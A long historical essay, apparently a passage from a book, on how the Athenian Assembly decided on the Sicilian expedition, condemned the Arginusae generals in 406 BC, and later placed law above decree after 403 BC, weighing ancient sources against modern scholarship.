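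Nicias then attacked Alcibiades without naming him, describing a man too young to command who wanted the war to pay for his horses. Alcibiades had supporters sitting around him, and Nicias asked the older men beside them not to vote for war just because they feared looking like cowards.

Nicias ended his speech by asking the presiding officer to put the expedition to the vote again. He told the officer not to worry about "a violation of the law", in Richard Crawley's translation, because with so many people sharing the responsibility nobody would hold it against him. His words suggest that the law forbade second votes, although the Athenians had taken one over Mytilene twelve years earlier and even Cleon, in Thucydides' report of his speech, did not call it illegal.

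The Greek verb in this passage, *anapsephizein*, means to put to the vote again a question the people have already decided. Scholars once knew it in prose before Aristotle only from Nicias's speech. Dover (1955), in *Anapsephisis in Fifth-Century Athens*, pointed out that it also appears in an inscription, so it was a recognised procedural term that Thucydides had not coined. Dover counted two kinds of motion as second votes: the original question put again in the same terms, and a motion to undo the decree that a particular man had proposed. The existence of a technical term suggests that Athenians did vote twice on some questions, though they could also have needed the term to forbid the practice.

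Other evidence suggests that second votes were legal. Under the decree that founded an Athenian colony at Brea, in Thrace, anyone who proposed repealing the decree would lose his citizen rights. That would have been an odd precaution if the law already protected every decree in the same way.

The presiding officer may have been worried more narrowly about departing from the agenda. The meeting was about how to equip the fleet, and the Council had apparently not put the expedition itself back on the agenda. In 427 the authorities had reopened the question of Mytilene themselves, but Nicias asked for a second vote from the platform in the middle of the debate. If so, agreeing would have been risky for the presiding officer even if second votes were lawful.

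Thucydides does not report whether the officer agreed, but the speakers who followed debated the expedition anyway, and most of them opposed cancelling it.

### Alcibiades' reply and Nicias's estimate

Alcibiades was a rich aristocrat who spent more than his income, and he hoped the command would bring him money and fame. He began his speech by saying that he had entered seven chariots at Olympia and come first, second and fourth, which had made other Greeks think Athens was stronger than it was. He also took credit for building the coalition that forced Sparta to risk everything in one battle at Mantinea.

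Alcibiades told the Athenians almost the opposite of what Nicias had said about Sicily. He said its cities were full of mixed crowds with no patriotism and few weapons, and would come over to Athens one by one if made a fair offer. He reminded the Athenians that they had sworn to help their allies there and had won their empire by helping whoever asked. He argued that Athens could not choose where its empire would stop, because it might be ruled by others if it stopped ruling them. He also warned that an active city would soon ruin itself if it became inactive.

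Stone classes this last argument as one of four fallacies in Athenian thinking, the belief that a people must go on acting in character. He thinks it echoes the Persian king Xerxes, who in Herodotus cites his predecessors' conquests to justify his doomed invasion of Greece. The argument is weak because it would justify any war. Alcibiades made a much better argument that the fleet made the venture safe, since Athens would control the sea and the army could stay if it was winning and leave if it was not. On that view, the worst outcome was a wasted summer. But the argument depended on Athens keeping control of the sea and on a general willing to leave.

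The debate had made the Athenians keener. Nicias saw that he could not argue them out of the expedition, so he tried to frighten them with the scale of the forces and supplies it would need. He listed seven Sicilian cities armed like Athens, with plenty of heavy infantry, archers and ships, and said that their greatest advantages were their cavalry and home-grown grain. Athens would need a huge fleet, a large army, and its own grain ships and bakers. He offered to give up his command to anyone who disagreed.

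Nicias had been the leading opponent of the expedition, so when he described a force that would make it as safe as possible, the audience took this as good advice. Stone reads the enormous force that followed as an attempt to guarantee success by planning, and thinks the Athenians might have held back if they had not believed in guarantees. According to Thucydides, everyone fell in love with the enterprise. The older men thought so large a force could not come to serious harm, the younger men wanted to see foreign places, and the common people expected wages now and an endless source of pay afterwards.

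Somebody then demanded that Nicias stop making excuses and name a figure. He reluctantly said they would need at least a hundred warships and five thousand heavy infantry. The Assembly gave the generals full powers to decide.

| Stage | Warships | Heavy infantry |
|---|---|---|
| First vote, spring 415 | 60 | no figure given |
| Nicias's estimate, five days later | at least 100 | at least 5,000 |
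| Force that sailed in 415 | 134 | 5,100 |
| Second force, 413 | about 73 | nearly 5,000 |

Nicias had warned about Sicilian horsemen, but he asked for archers and slingers to deal with them, and the first force sailed with only thirty cavalry.

The Athenians took their time over the decision. They sent men to inspect Sicily, waited for their report, held two meetings and heard the expedition's best-informed opponent speak twice. By the last vote they had been told how strong Sicily was, but they had also heard an account that contradicted this, and the only men sent to look at the island had brought back a false report.

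### Silence on the Pnyx

Some Athenians still disliked the plan. In Crawley's translation of the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, they kept quiet because they feared appearing unpatriotic if they raised their hands against it. In Henry Dale's translation, they feared seeming "ill-affected to the state", which is a little more sinister because it suggests that their neighbours might have suspected them of disloyalty as well as timidity.

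Crawley's translation also calls these men "the few". Thucydides, who was in exile, could hardly have known how many there were, and neither could the officials judging the vote. If, for example, 6,000 men attended and 3,100 privately opposed the expedition, but a thousand of those opponents kept their hands down, the officials would have seen 2,900 hands for it and 2,100 against, and declared it comfortably passed. Nothing suggests that opponents were a majority in 415, when most of the speakers were in favour. But once some opponents were afraid to vote, the show of hands could no longer establish whether a majority supported the expedition.

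The silence of the war's opponents also misled everyone watching. Each silent man saw fewer hands raised against the war than there were opponents of it, so he had less reason to raise his own. A Swiss voter who fills in a ballot at home does not face this problem, at least when voting. The Athenians could also have avoided it if they had voted on wars by ballot.

### The recall of Alcibiades

One night while the fleet was getting ready, someone damaged the faces of most of Athens's Hermae, the square stone images of the god Hermes that stood in doorways. People took this as a bad omen for the voyage and a sign of a plot against the democracy. The Assembly offered rewards for information, and immunity to any citizen, foreigner or slave who reported other acts of impiety. Informers described young men damaging other statues while drunk and mock celebrations of secret religious rites in private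 houses, but gave no information about the Hermae. They also implicated Alcibiades.

Alcibiades denied the charge and asked for a trial before he sailed. He said it would be foolish to send him out in command of so large an army before the case was settled. His rivals wanted to postpone the trial, because the army was on his side and the people might acquit him. They had other speakers argue that the fleet should not wait, and planned to bring a worse charge while he was away. The Assembly ordered him to sail without a trial.

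After the expedition reached Sicily, Athens sent a ship to bring Alcibiades home. He escaped on the way and went to Sparta, where he advised the enemy. Lamachus died in the fighting outside Syracuse in 414, which left Nicias, who had opposed the expedition, in sole command.

On the evidence available in 415, either trying Alcibiades at once or leaving him alone until he returned would have been defensible. Instead, the Assembly let him sail, then recalled him for trial, and lost the expedition's strongest advocate to Sparta. The charge of demagoguery holds up well here, but against Alcibiades' rivals, who used a religious scare to get rid of a competitor.

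### Bad news and a second army

The Athenians had almost walled Syracuse in when a Spartan general, Gylippus, got into the city with reinforcements. In the winter of 414 Nicias wrote home that his army could not cope even with the enemy already in front of it, and that more were on their way. In the letter, as given in the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, he told the Athenians that they loved to hear the best side of things and then blamed whoever had told them when things turned out badly, so he had thought it safer to tell them the truth. He said they must either recall the army or send another just as large, with a great deal of money and a general to replace him, because he had a kidney disease.

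The Athenians voted to send a second army. They refused to let Nicias resign, but gave him Eurymedon and Demosthenes as colleagues. Eurymedon left at about the winter solstice with ten ships and 120 talents, and Demosthenes was to bring the main force.

The Athenians may have been wasting more money on a failing campaign when they sent a second army to Sicily. But what they had already spent was irrelevant if that army could win, and the Syracusans were dismayed when it arrived. The *History of the Peloponnesian War* gives no speeches about Nicias's letter, so nobody knows what the Athenians thought their chances were. Their decision to keep Nicias in command is harder to defend, because he was ill, had never believed in the expedition, and had just asked to be replaced.

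Nicias was partly to blame for the vote. In 415 he had said the expedition would need an enormous force, hoping the Athenians would decide to stay at home, but they voted for it. Now he again offered them a choice between giving up and doubling the commitment, without saying which he favoured. Meanwhile, as he had predicted in his first speech, the Spartans invaded Attica and fortified Decelea, within sight of Athens, so the city was sending its second army abroad with an enemy garrison close to home.

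### Why Nicias would not leave

Demosthenes attacked the heights above Syracuse soon after he arrived, but the attack failed. He wanted to take the army home while the ships could still get out, but Nicias refused.

In the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Nicias tells the other officers that the Athenians would never forgive a retreat they had not voted for. He says the people judging the generals would not have seen the facts for themselves, and would believe the first clever speaker who slandered the generals. He expects the soldiers now shouting about their danger to shout in Athens that their generals had taken bribes. Knowing the Athenians, he would rather be killed by the enemy than unjustly condemned at home.

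Nicias's fear of a trial was reasonable. In 424 Athens had exiled two generals and fined a third, Eurymedon, for coming home from Sicily, on the charge that they had taken bribes to leave. Eurymedon was now at Syracuse and wanted to leave anyway. Nicias also had a better reason for staying, since he had private information that Syracuse was running out of money, and some people inside the city were urging him not to give up. He was undecided between staying and leaving, so fear of a trial alone does not explain the delay.

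The threat of punishment had made a sensible retreat more dangerous to Nicias than to his men. Athenians prosecuted generals to keep them honest, and a people that sends armies abroad needs some way of doing that. But at Syracuse the prospect of a trial encouraged him to use the lack of an Assembly vote as an excuse not to retreat, when he had no time to obtain one. It is hard to excuse him for weighing his reputation against the lives of the whole army.

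More enemy troops arrived, and sickness spread in the camp. Nicias dropped his opposition to leaving, asking only that there be no open vote, in case the enemy heard of it. The army was about to sail when there was a lunar eclipse. Most of the soldiers wanted to wait, and Nicias, who put great faith in divination, would not even discuss leaving until the twenty-seven days the soothsayers prescribed had passed.

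The Syracusans attacked before then, won a battle in the harbour, killed Eurymedon and blocked the harbour mouth with moored ships. The Athenians manned about 110 vessels but failed to break out. They still had about sixty ships to the enemy's fifty or fewer, but the crews were too demoralised to go back on board. The army marched inland, with cavalry and javelin-throwers attacking it the whole way, and split in two during a panic at night. Demosthenes surrendered with 6,000 men. The Syracusans caught the other half at the river Assinarus and killed great numbers of men who were fighting one another to get at the water.

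The Syracusans executed both generals and put the prisoners, at least 7,000 of them, into stone quarries. Each man got half a pint of water and a pint of grain a day. After about seventy days the Syracusans sold the prisoners as slaves, except for the Athenians and the Greeks from Sicily and Italy who had fought on the Athenian side.

Thucydides says that at least 40,000 people began the march, which is difficult to reconcile with his other figures. Demosthenes had rather more than half the army, which would be over 20,000, yet only 6,000 surrendered with him a few days later, after one day of heavy attack. Many had deserted or died on the way, but the total of 40,000 may also be too high. Subtracting the prisoners from that total does not give the number of dead, because some men escaped and Syracusan soldiers secretly kept many others to sell. Athens certainly lost both fleets and nearly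 everyone it had sent.

### One historian, two explanations

In his account of the debates, Thucydides blames a popular craving for conquest that swept aside good advice. But earlier in the work, in a passage on Pericles and his successors, he gives a different explanation. In Crawley's translation of the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, he says the expedition failed less through a miscalculation of the enemy's power than because the people at home were too busy with intrigues for the leadership to support it properly. C. F. Smith's translation calls the expedition a failure "of management" more than of judgment. The passage continues to the end of the war, so Thucydides must have written it after 404.

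The second explanation does not fit the narrative well. The Athenians gave Nicias a larger force than he wanted in 415, sent him cavalry the next year, and sent a second army when he asked for one. The removal of Alcibiades by rivals competing for the people's favour does fit. If that is what the *History of the Peloponnesian War* means by intrigue, both explanations can be partly true, since one concerns the decision to go and the other what happened afterwards.

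The passage on Pericles also implies that the plan could have worked, and some modern historians agree. In *The Peace of Nicias and the Sicilian Expedition* (1981), Donald Kagan thought the original plan for sixty ships was a limited risk, because Athens had sent as many to Sicily before and could have lost them all without being crippled. He thought Nicias turned it into a dangerous gamble by making it bigger. Rood (2017) studies how later writers used this history and traces in their work the idea that Athens could have avoided defeat.

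The siege came close enough to success to make this believable. But even after taking Syracuse, Athens would still have had to rule Sicily from far away. Nicias raised this problem in the debate, and neither Alcibiades nor anyone else seems to have answered him. The vote to go was probably a mistake even with sixty ships. Later decisions turned it into a catastrophe, several of which Athenians made hoping to reduce the risk.

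Stone is more critical of Pericles, and finds that Athens had the same appetite for foreign adventures and the same confidence at the start of the war as it did in 415. Many other scholars see the expedition as a break with Pericles' careful strategy. If Stone is right, better leadership of the Periclean kind might have delayed the expedition without removing the desire for it.

### The news reaches Athens

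At first the Athenians refused to believe what had happened, even when respectable soldiers who had escaped told them. Once they accepted it, they were angry with the soothsayers and furious with the speakers who had promoted the expedition, "just as if they had not themselves voted it", as Thucydides puts it. Diodotus had complained in 427 of this habit of blaming only the advisers. The voters had some excuse this time. The report on Egesta's money was false, and Alcibiades had assured them that the fleet could always bring the army home, although Nicias had warned them against the expedition.

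After the defeat in Sicily, the Athenians had too few ships, crews and heavy infantry, and not enough money. They expected the Syracusans to sail against Piraeus at any moment and their own allies to revolt, but they decided to keep fighting. They found timber for a new fleet, took steps to hold their allies, cut spending in the city, and elected a board of older men to advise them on business as it arose. An oligarchy briefly replaced the democracy in 411, but Athens held out until 404.

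## The trial of the Arginusae generals, 406 BC

Seven years after the disaster at Syracuse, the Athenians won a major sea battle and then executed six of the generals who had won it. The fullest account is in Xenophon's *Hellenica*, which continues Thucydides' unfinished history. Xenophon was an Athenian who admired Socrates and disliked democracy. He was living in Athens at the time, so he either saw the trial or could question people who had. Diodorus, a Sicilian Greek who compiled a world history from older books in the first century BC, gives a different account in places.

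### The men in the water

In the summer of 406 a Spartan fleet trapped the Athenian general Conon at Mytilene. Athens sent a relief force under eight generals, who met the Spartans off the Arginusae, small islands between Lesbos and the mainland. The Athenians had more ships but worse crews, so they arranged their line to stop the enemy from breaking through it. After a long fight the Spartan commander fell overboard and vanished, and his fleet fled after losing about seventy ships.

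The Athenians lost twenty-five ships. A trireme carried about two hundred men, so some five thousand were drowning or clinging to wreckage, and Xenophon says that only a few reached the shore. Among the generals, Diomedon wanted the whole fleet to go back for the survivors, while Erasinides wanted it to sail at once against the Spartan ships still blockading Mytilene. Thrasyllus suggested doing both, and the others agreed. They assigned forty-seven ships to the rescue, under captains who included Theramenes and Thrasybulus, and planned to take the rest to Mytilene. Then a violent storm kept both squadrons where they were.

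Theramenes had helped set up the oligarchy of 411 and then helped bring it down. Thrasybulus, a democrat, would later lead the exiles home. Since the generals had ordered the rescue and the captains had failed to carry it out, each group could blame the other.

### A hearing that ran out of daylight

The Assembly dismissed all the generals except Conon, who had missed the battle, and elected Adeimantus and Philocles to serve with him. Xenophon gives no reason for the dismissals. Two of the eight generals who had fought, Protomachus and Aristogenes, did not return to Athens. When the other six returned, a democratic leader named Archedemus accused Erasinides of keeping public money and of misconduct as general, and a court jailed him. The other five reported to the Council on the battle and the storm. The Council jailed them too and handed them over to the Assembly.

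At the Assembly, Theramenes led the attack on the generals for abandoning the shipwrecked men. He produced a letter in which they had blamed only the storm, as proof that they held nobody else responsible. The generals had apparently written it that way to protect him. Euryptolemus, a kinsman of one of the accused, later told the Assembly that they had meant to name Theramenes and Thrasybulus as the men in charge of the rescue, but two colleagues had talked them out of it.

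The generals could speak only briefly, although Xenophon says the law entitled them to more time. They said that if anyone was to blame for the failed rescue, it was the captains, but that they would not accuse the captains falsely, because the storm had made a rescue impossible. Pilots and many shipmates confirmed this. The Assembly was close to believing them, and many citizens stood up to offer bail. But it was getting too dark to see raised hands, so the Assembly postponed its decision and asked the Council to propose how the men should be tried.

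The Athenians were fairly calm before the delay and furious after it. Madison thought a delay would have the opposite effect, giving an angry people time to recover its reason.

### Callixenus's motion

Between the two meetings the Athenians celebrated the Apaturia, a festival at which families gathered, and many families that year had somebody missing. According to Xenophon, Theramenes and his friends arranged for a large number of people to come to the next Assembly in black with their hair cropped, pretending to be relatives of the dead. They also got a member of the Council, Callixenus, to accuse the generals there. (Carleton Brownson's translation says they bribed him, but the Greek verb can also mean "persuaded".)

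The Council adopted a motion, drafted by Callixenus, declaring that the Athenians had heard both sides at the previous meeting and should now vote by tribe. Each tribe would have two urns, one for guilty and one for not guilty, and a single ballot would decide the case of all eight men. If convicted, they would die and the state would take their property. The question was whether the generals were guilty of failing to pick up the men who had won the battle. Kapellos (2019) points out in *Xenophon and Lysias on the Arginousai Trial* that this wording gave the credit for the victory to the drowned crews. It also left out the storm, and nobody denied that the generals had failed to pick the men up.

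A man then told the meeting that he had survived by floating on a meal-tub. He said his drowning comrades had asked him to report that the generals had abandoned the bravest defenders of Athens.

Euryptolemus and some others served a summons on Callixenus for making an illegal proposal, which should have suspended the motion until a court had ruled on it. Some people applauded, but most shouted that it was, in Brownson's translation, "monstrous if the people were to be prevented from doing whatever they wished". Lyciscus moved that the objectors should be judged by the same vote as the generals unless they withdrew the summons, and they withdrew it. Some of the presiding officers then refused to put the motion to a vote. Callixenus threatened them with the same charge, and the crowd shouted for their prosecution. Xenophon reports that all of them gave way except Socrates, who said he would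 do nothing against the law.

Xenophon calls Socrates the chairman that day in another work, but in the *Hellenica*, as in Plato's *Apology*, he is only one of the presiding officers. The second version seems more likely, because a chairman who refused to hold the vote could probably have delayed it, and Socrates did not. However, a later dialogue wrongly attributed to Plato says the final vote was postponed for a day, apparently so that more compliant officers could take over.

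### Euryptolemus and the votes

With his legal challenge gone, Euryptolemus argued for separate trials. He offered the Assembly a choice of two existing procedures, both harsh. Under the decree of Cannonus, a man accused of wronging the people had to plead before them in chains, and if convicted he died in a pit reserved for criminals. Under the law on traitors and temple-robbers, a court tried the accused, and if convicted he lost his property and the right to burial in Attica. Euryptolemus said that his kinsman Pericles, a son of the famous statesman, could be tried first. He asked only that each of the six men in custody have his own day, with time set aside for the accusers, the defence and the vote, so the trials would have taken less than a week.

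Euryptolemus reminded the Athenians that they had allowed Aristarchus a full day to defend himself, though he had helped to overthrow the democracy and had betrayed a border fort to Thebes. He asked why they were in such a hurry, when they could follow the law and still kill or acquit anyone they liked. He warned that if they killed an innocent man, they would find repentance "painful and unavailing".

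Xenophon wrote this version of the speech himself, after the Athenians had in fact repented, so the warning may owe something to hindsight. The proposal is better evidence, because the Assembly voted on it. By my count of the steps in the *Hellenica*, Athenian bodies took at least eight decisions about these men:

| Who decided | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Should the generals stay in office? | All dismissed except Conon |
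| Court | Erasinides, on money and misconduct | Prison |
| Council | The other five who had come home | Prison, and referral to the Assembly |
| Assembly, earlier hearing | Whether to decide that evening | Postponed; Council to propose a procedure |
| Council | Callixenus's draft | Adopted |
| Assembly, later hearing | Separate trials or a single vote? | Separate trials |
| Assembly, same question again | Separate trials or a single vote? | A single vote |
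| Assembly, by ballot | Are the generals guilty? | All eight condemned |

The reversal came after a man called Menecles objected under oath to the result. Xenophon does not say what his objection was. Brownson thought Menecles was questioning whether Euryptolemus's proposal was legal, but such a challenge should legally have suspended the debate, which instead continued. Carawan, in *The Trial of the Arginousai Generals and the Dawn of «Judicial Review»*, finds it more natural to take the objection as a demand for a recount.

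If he is right, the show of hands was probably close. The officials who had to judge it by eye had just heard the crowd call for their prosecution, so they had an obvious reason to see a majority for Callixenus. Much the same crowd voted twice on the same question, whereas the second meeting on Mytilene could have drawn different people. Some voters may have changed their minds, or the officials may have announced a different winner even though the votes had not changed.

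The ballot that followed gave frightened voters little protection. Each voter had to put his vote into one of two urns, and his neighbours could see which he chose unless something hid the urns.

Judging eight men by one vote can also produce a verdict that separate trials would not. Suppose that a third of the voters blamed only Erasinides for the deaths, a third only Thrasyllus and a third only Diomedon, and that each voter would condemn all eight to make sure the man he blamed was punished. The voters would acquit each of the three by two to one in separate trials, but condemn them all unanimously in a single vote. The generals' cases did differ. Diomedon had wanted to send every ship to the rescue, and another general, whom Diodorus names as Lysias, had been shipwrecked and needed rescuing himself.

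The six in custody died soon after the vote.

### Whether the trial was illegal

Plato and Xenophon both thought the procedure was illegal, but the law it broke is surprisingly hard to identify. Carawan points out that Athens had no constitutional document guaranteeing due process and no statute that expressly guaranteed every citizen a jury trial. Euryptolemus named two lawful ways of trying the generals, but no law that ruled out the one Callixenus proposed. The Council kept its oath not to put a citizen to death without a vote of the people.

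In Carawan's view, an "unlawful" act in 406 usually meant an abuse of power, in which someone in authority treated a weaker person in a way that custom did not allow. Athenians came to think of their laws as a complete written code, which no decree could contradict, only after reorganising them from 403 onwards. Euryptolemus made a new argument when he told the people that they too could abuse their power.

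Athens had imposed rushed or collective punishments before. Some years earlier it had executed all but one of a board of treasurers before evidence of their innocence came out. In Aristophanes' *Lysistrata*, produced in 411, a chorus of old men vows to punish a group of rebellious women together in a single vote. Carawan thinks Athenians had faced criticism for such proceedings, though probably not because they were plainly illegal.

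Kapellos is more confident that the trial broke the law. He argues that Athens had a law against executing anyone without a proper trial, and that the generals never got a proper trial. He thinks a defendant in a public trial could normally have spoken for up to three hours, and notes that Diodorus also says the crowd would not let the generals speak. Other scholars think the trial broke no law.

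Callixenus had an answer to this, since his motion treated the earlier meeting as the trial. But the Assembly had ended that meeting by asking the Council how to try the generals, so those who voted for this evidently did not think they had just tried them.

So the single vote was at least a serious departure from custom, and perhaps not clearly illegal by the standards of 406. The threat against Euryptolemus is much harder to defend. He was using Athens' procedure for testing whether a proposal was lawful, and the crowd forced him to stop by threatening his life. According to Carawan, the presiding officers seem to have regarded forcing him to stop as the main illegality. If the motion had been lawful, Callixenus could have defended it in court after some delay.

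### Theramenes and the mourners

In Xenophon's account, Theramenes attacked generals who had tried to protect him, but Diodorus says the generals started the quarrel. They suspected that Theramenes and Thrasybulus were blaming them at home, so they wrote to the people that those two had been responsible for recovering the dead. Theramenes defended himself and turned his supporters against the generals. In Diodorus's account, the main grievance was the failure to bring back the dead for burial, and the relatives came to the Assembly in mourning of their own accord to beg the people to punish the generals.

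Kapellos rejects this account of how the quarrel began because Diodorus probably took it from Ephorus, a fourth-century historian who portrayed Theramenes as a good democrat, and Kapellos does not believe that portrayal. But Xenophon himself records a similar claim. Sano notes in *O povo arrependido* that Xenophon later describes a debate among the oligarchs who ruled Athens in 404, in which Critias says that Theramenes failed to rescue the men and then accused the generals to save himself. Theramenes replies that the generals had accused him first. Neither is a good witness, because Critias was trying to have Theramenes killed and Theramenes was pleading for his life.

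The best evidence for Xenophon's version is the letter, which Theramenes showed to a large meeting and which would therefore have been risky for a historian to invent. But the generals could have written more than once, blaming the storm in an official report and naming the captains later, when they heard they were in trouble. Either way, Theramenes had good reason to be frightened, because he was the next person to blame if the Assembly decided that a rescue had been possible.

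The story of the fake mourners is harder to believe. Kapellos defends it by arguing that Athens was too big for everyone to know everyone else, so impostors could have gone unnoticed, but this shows only that the trick could have worked. Athens had lost the crews of twenty-five ships, so there were many real mourners, and Theramenes would have needed only to encourage them to come. Xenophon might have heard a rumour spread by the generals' friends. If the mourners were real, genuine grief and anger swayed the Assembly more than Xenophon allows, and the plot was less important.

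### Anger and deliberation

Dustin Gish made the strongest modern defence of the Assembly in 2012, arguing that the people acted deliberately to protect the democracy. As Sano summarises his case, this was not mob rule, because the proceedings lasted several days and included at least seven votes. Gish regards the shouting as a normal way for citizens to express approval or disapproval, and points out that Xenophon never uses the word "anger" in his account. The oligarchic coup of 411 had happened only five years earlier, so Athenians had reason to worry about powerful men who seemed to put themselves above the people.

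Gish is right that the trial was not a riot. The Athenians debated, heard witnesses and even voted once for the more careful procedure. But the number of votes does not show how freely people cast them. Several of the decisions came before the festival, and after it the crowd threatened the objectors and then the officials.

The political explanation, that the Athenians were defending democracy against its enemies, also fits the accused badly. Sano observes that Thrasyllus and Diomedon had joined the democratic resistance to the oligarchy, while their chief accuser, Theramenes, would soon help to run another oligarchy. Thrasybulus was a democrat who shared responsibility for the rescue, yet nobody seems to have tried to prosecute him.

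Sano argues that anger drives Xenophon's account of the trial, even though he does not name it there. In his *Memorabilia*, Xenophon says the people were angry with Socrates for refusing to put the motion to a vote. Greeks also regarded remorse as the usual result of acting in anger, and Xenophon ends the episode with the people's remorse. Sano suggests that his portrait of the people is therefore kinder than most readers think, because Athenians considered a crime worse if it was premeditated. Plato, in the *Laws*, recommended a lighter penalty for a man who kills in sudden anger and regrets it at once. On this view, the Assembly would look worse if Gish showed that it condemned the generals with a clear head.

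That is a good answer to Gish's reading of Xenophon, but Sano makes clear that she is studying how Xenophon tells the story, and a writer can use anger and regret to shape a story out of more complicated events. People had several possible reasons to resent the generals. Some historians think slave owners were angry that the city had freed slaves who rowed in the battle. The simplest motive is still that thousands of men had drowned after winning a battle, and their families wanted somebody punished.

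### The defeat at Aegospotami

In 405 the Spartan admiral Lysander captured nearly the whole Athenian fleet on the beach at Aegospotami, in the Hellespont, while many of the crews were ashore looking for food. Athens could not replace the ships and surrendered the following spring. The Athenians may have lost the war because they had killed their best generals, but the order of events alone does not prove it.

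The order of events weakens this argument. The Assembly had dismissed the victors of Arginusae before it tried them, and had already chosen Adeimantus and Philocles, who both commanded at Aegospotami along with Conon. If the Assembly had acquitted the six, they would have been private citizens. The Athenians might have elected them again for 405, and their experience would have been useful, but Conon's experience did not save the fleet.

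The executions could also have done harm by making other generals afraid of the Assembly, as Nicias had been in Sicily. That fear could easily explain why Conon, who escaped from the defeat at Aegospotami with a few ships, went to Cyprus instead of going home. It is less clear how fear of a trial would have led the generals to leave their ships poorly guarded within reach of the enemy.

In a speech of 403 or 402, the orator Lysias (not the executed general of that name) instead accused the men who became the oligarchs of 404 of doing all they could to lose the battle. He was prosecuting one of them, so he had a strong motive to make the accusation. The executions probably left Athens with fewer good commanders, but there is no evidence that they decided the battle.

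### Repentance

Not long after the executions, according to Xenophon, the Athenians repented. They voted to bring complaints against Callixenus and four others for deceiving the people, and to make them provide sureties until their trial. Nobody charged Theramenes. The men who stood surety kept the five accused in confinement. Xenophon does not name the four accused with Callixenus. Kapellos thinks they were Archedemus, Timocrates, Lyciscus and Menecles, who had all taken some part against the generals, but this is a guess.

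As they had after the Sicilian expedition, the Athenians blamed those who had advised them. False witnesses and sham mourners may have misled them, but they had less excuse this time because Euryptolemus had told them before the vote about the storm, the rescue plan and the danger of killing innocent men.

Some scholars doubt how far the regret went, because a few years later Lysias argued to a jury that Athenians who had put victorious generals to death should not spare the oligarchs. Gish takes this as approval of the sentence. But the comparison would work at least as well on jurors who thought the generals had suffered too harshly, since the oligarchs deserved punishment so much more. Plato has Socrates tell another jury, in 399, that they had all come to see the trial as illegal. "All" is probably an exaggeration, and Kapellos goes too far in inferring a formal decree that said so. But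 Plato would hardly have given Socrates, on trial for his life, a claim that most readers knew to be false.

The Athenians never tried Callixenus. He and the others escaped in 404, during the civil strife in which the democratic leader Cleophon died. He returned with the democrats the next year. An amnesty protected him from prosecution, but everyone hated him, and he starved to death.

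## The legal limits Athens put on its assembly after 403 BC

### Two oligarchies and an amnesty

By the time Callixenus came home in 403, Athens had lost its democracy twice in eight years, both times by a vote of the Assembly. In 411, two years after the disaster in Sicily, oligarchic conspirators murdered several opponents and frightened the others into silence. They called the Assembly to Colonus, outside the city walls. According to Thucydides, the Assembly lifted the penalties for unlawful proposals, then handed power to a council of Four Hundred, and nobody spoke against either step. The Four Hundred lasted about four months, and Athens had its full democracy back by 410.

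The second oligarchy was much bloodier. After Athens surrendered in 404, the Assembly put thirty men in charge under pressure from a Spartan garrison. The Thirty executed about 1,500 people without trial, according to the notes to the orator Andocides' speech *On the Mysteries* on Perseus, an online library of ancient texts. That is 250 times the number of generals the democracy had executed in 406. A speaker in Xenophon claims that the Thirty killed almost more Athenians in eight months than the Peloponnesians had in ten years of war. This is surely an exaggeration, but his listeners had lived through both.

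Critics of the Assembly have to compare its worst decisions with the record of the Thirty, the government that the democracy's leading opponents in Athens set up when they had the chance. The comparison is imperfect, because Sparta had helped to install the Thirty, and they were not the small, respected senate that Madison wanted.

In the winter of 404, exiled democrats under Thrasybulus seized Phyle, a fort on the northern frontier, and then Piraeus. By February 403 they had beaten the Thirty, whose survivors fled to Eleusis. The Spartan king Pausanias allowed the democracy to return that September, according to Livius' *Citizenship for the liberators of Athens*.

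The Athenians then swore to hold no grievance against any fellow citizen except the Thirty, the ten men who had governed Piraeus for them, and the Eleven, the officials who had carried out arrests and executions for the Thirty. The oath covered even these men if they submitted to an audit of their conduct in office. Andocides gives the example of Meletus, who had arrested Leon of Salamis for the Thirty. The Thirty put Leon to death, but the amnesty prevented his sons from prosecuting Meletus. Andocides was on trial over an old offence, so he had a strong reason to make the amnesty sound broad, but the jurors had sworn the same oath and could check what he said about it.

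Enforcing the amnesty took some ruthlessness. Aristotle reports that when one of the returning democrats began to pursue old grudges, Archinus had the Council execute him without trial, and that nobody broke the amnesty after that.

### Law above decree

After restoring democracy, the Athenians first put the old laws of Solon and Draco back in force. They soon discovered that these laws made many citizens liable to punishment for what they had done during the upheavals. The Assembly therefore ordered a revision of all the laws, and officials had the approved ones inscribed in a portico in the marketplace.

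Andocides lists the rules that followed. Magistrates could not enforce a law that was not inscribed. No decree of the Council or the Assembly could override a law. Laws had to apply to all Athenians alike and could not be aimed at an individual. In public prosecutions, courts could apply only laws passed since the revision began. The texts of these laws also appear in the manuscripts of his speech, but Canevaro and Harris, in *The Authenticity of the Documents at Andocides' On the Mysteries*, argue that they are later forgeries inserted into it. Andocides also states the rules in his own words, so the evidence for them does not depend on those texts alone. But he leaves out the exception that allowed a law about one person if 6,000 citizens approved it by secret ballot.

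A decree could now deal only with a particular person or situation, or apply for a limited time, and it had to agree with every existing law. Canevaro, in *Athenian Constitutionalism*, points out how much further this went than a modern constitution, which protects a short list of basic rules. In Athens, a decree could fall because it contradicted a law about inheritance, or a tax, or the upkeep of a sanctuary. (Switzerland reserves its stricter test, the double majority, for constitutional changes and a few other matters.)

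The Athenians seem to have kept general rules out of their decrees, with few exceptions. According to *Nomos ep' andri in Fourth-Century Athens*, historians know of only five general rules that the Assembly passed as decrees between 403 and 322. It passed one in 347/6 and four between 340 and 338, all during wars with Philip of Macedon, and may have used decrees because the proper procedure was too slow.

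Under the new hierarchy, the Assembly still made most of the dangerous decisions. It declared war, sent out fleets and dealt with rebellious allies by decree, and a bad decree on such a matter did not necessarily contradict any law. The rule against targeting individuals protected only Athenians, and nothing in Andocides' list would have helped the people of Mytilene.

### How to pass a law

Canevaro reconstructs the fourth-century lawmaking procedure (*nomothesia*) from speeches by Demosthenes. The Council first had to put lawmaking on the agenda. The Assembly then voted on whether to accept proposals for new laws, before considering any particular one. If it agreed, anyone could draft a law, and the drafts stayed on public display for a month. After that the Assembly fixed a date for the lawmakers (*nomothetai*) to meet, and elected advocates to defend any existing law that a draft contradicted.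 The proposer had to go to court against these advocates and get the old law repealed before the lawmakers could vote on the new one.

In the spring of 415, the Assembly voted for a war and more than doubled the size of the war within a week. After 403, a man with a new law needed at least a month, and had to persuade the Council, the Assembly and the lawmakers, as well as a jury if his law contradicted an old one. The month gave opponents time to read the text and find somebody to speak against it.

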